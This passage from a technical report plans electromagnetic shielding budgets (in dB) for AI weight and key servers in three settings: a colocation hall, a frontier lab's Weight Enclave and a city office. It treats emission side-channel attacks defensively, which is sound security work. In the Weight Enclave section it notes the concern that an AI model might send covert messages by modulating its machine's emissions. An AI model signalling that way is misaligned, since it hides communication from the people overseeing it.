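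Key servers should get the full specification. A published attack recovered an AES key in five minutes from 1 metre. A rack needs about 75 dB of attenuation to make that attack take three years, including 20 dB to allow for improvements in the attack. The full specification leaves a further 25 dB for wear and a poorly fitted cable. The extra cost is modest for a small enclosure without liquid cooling.

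Power filters are a bad place to save money, because a power cable can carry signals past a guarded perimeter. If the GPU racks share a shielded room, the operator can install full-specification filters where power enters the room and simpler ones at each rack.

A company that has adopted the SL5 draft should record why it chose 80 dB, because the draft's purchasing rule still cites the full specification. It can also ask suppliers to quote for 60, 80 and 100 dB before committing.

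### Three attenuation budgets

The table applies the fifth step to three sites. Each column starts from a published attack on an unshielded device and assumes that ordinary cabinets provide no attenuation, because nobody has published a figure for them. The two GPU cases assume 50 usable recordings a second.

| | Fine-tuned adapter in a shared hall | Frontier model's architecture on a guarded campus | Encryption key in a city building |
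|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack | 300,000 recordings at 1 m show one weight's influence | One recording at 5 m reveals most layer settings | Five minutes at 1 m reveals a key |
| Time to protect the secret | Six months: +34 dB | Three years: +97 dB | Three years: +55 dB |
| Allowance for better attacks | +20 dB | +20 dB | +20 dB |
| Nearest receiver | 0.3 m: +10 dB | 100 m: −26 dB | 3 m, through a wall: −15 dB |
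| **Shortfall** | **64 dB** | **91 dB** | **60 dB** |

The key has the strongest case for a rack despite having the smallest shortfall, because its figure is based on an attack that recovered the whole secret. The adapter's figure is based on a test that showed only that a weight affected the signal.

### A fine-tuned model in a shared hall

The company in this case adapts an openly available model and serves it from a *colocation* hall, where several tenants rent racks and share power, cooling and network connections. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026).

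The adversary could be a neighboring tenant whose receiver looks like a server, sits inches away, and has mains power for the length of the lease. Shah and Feldman add that landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor, and that short-term contractors who swap servers could plant a device or replace a part.

Even so, this company should not buy a shielded rack. The architecture is the easiest thing to learn from the system's emissions, and the base model's architecture is already public. No one has shown how to recover an unknown adapter from across an aisle. More likely threats are a contractor who opens the machine, someone using a stolen login, or a customer who trains an imitation on the model's replies.

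The hall is also a bad place for a shielded rack. Metal floors and cable trays would make the rack hard to isolate electrically. Other tenants' cables may run close by, and *MIL-HDBK-232A* warns that cables passing through a zone of emissions can pick up signals and carry them out of the building.

The company can get 20 dB of attenuation by renting the racks on either side and filling them with its own less sensitive machines, which moves the nearest stranger from 0.3 to 3 metres away. It should also ask for a locked private area, tamper sensors on its racks and a lease that requires the landlord to name the neighbours. A US rule from January 2025 would have required companies to host model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. If the adapter is valuable enough for a state to target, the company should leave the hall,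 because a shielded rack would not keep the contractors out.

The decision would change if researchers recovered unknown weights or private prompts from a data-centre GPU with its case closed. It would also be reasonable to act if a test detected leakage at the neighbouring rack's position, particularly if the company handled medical or legal conversations. The prompts would then be the secret to protect, and an attacker might need to record each one only once.

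### A frontier laboratory's Weight Enclave

The laboratory owns a guarded campus and keeps outsiders at least 100 metres from the machines. Its adversary is the most capable kind of state. The laboratory has already isolated its network, vetted its staff and controlled its backups.

The architecture sets the requirement here at 91 dB. A new shielded room with 100 dB of attenuation would meet it, but a typical 60 dB retrofit would fall 31 dB short. The true requirement is probably lower, because the attacker would have to align nearly five billion recordings of a model spread over many GPUs. But the laboratory is building anyway, and shielding added later would work less well.

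It should therefore build a shielded room for the Weight Enclave and put full-specification racks around the key servers inside. The GPUs don't need individual enclosures as long as everyone who enters is cleared for the model or under escort. If technicians without clearance have to work there often, 80 dB racks become worthwhile.

The room should hold nothing but the enclave. One of the SL5 draft's reasons for shielded racks is that an AI model might send messages by varying its machine's emissions, and a less protected computer in the same room could receive them. The draft already places AI-run experiments outside the enclave, so the laboratory only has to put the machines used for them in another room.

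A laboratory that strictly follows the SL5 draft still has to buy shielded GPU racks or justify in writing that the room is "equivalent". An outside emissions specialist should review that justification.

Three findings would favour racks around the GPUs:

- a measurement of weight-dependent signals several metres from a closed, working AI rack
- an attack that recovers weights at a distance without knowing the neighbouring weights
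- the discovery of a hidden receiver inside a Red Zone

If a new version of the standard required shielded racks even inside a shielded room, companies that follow it would have to use them. The laboratory could use a cheaper room if tests at the fence, run with the room's doors open and the machines under a normal load, found no trace of the architecture even after long averaging.

### A small server in a city building

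The last machine is a key server that draws less than a kilowatt. It sits in a rented office with unknown neighbours above, below and on both sides, and its keys unlock a valuable model stored elsewhere. A state could rent the office next door and record the server's emissions for years.

The first question is whether the server has to be there. Moving it to a guarded campus where the nearest receiver is 100 metres away would cut the shortfall from 60 to 35 dB, and changing the keys every week would bring it down to 13 dB, both without any metal shielding.

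If the server must stay in the city, it should get a shielded rack built to the full specification. It has few other machines nearby to mask its signals, and the operator can't control the surrounding space. Shielding the whole office would need the landlord's consent, and the 60 dB typical of a retrofit would leave no margin. The server draws under a kilowatt, so it avoids the cooling and power problems that rule out catalogue racks for large AI systems.

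The order must include power filters, because the neighbours may share the building's electrical supply. Network traffic should leave by fibre.

A small inference server in the same office doesn't need a shielded rack if it runs an open model on ordinary requests. If it handles conversations that a state would want, it belongs on a guarded site, with only the users' terminals left in the city. Those terminals would need their own assessment, since their screens and cables carry the same conversations. An eight-GPU server that uses 24 kilowatts produces too much heat for the catalogue racks with published heat limits, which is another reason to move it.

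The operator could cancel the key server's rack if a specialist averaged as many measurements as a real attacker could and still found no key-dependent signal at the neighbours' walls or on the power cable. It could also cancel if the keys moved into a tamper-resistant device that had passed an independent test for radio leakage. If the encrypted model existed only on an isolated campus, with no copy that an outsider could reach, a stolen key would be useless, and the money would be better spent protecting the file.
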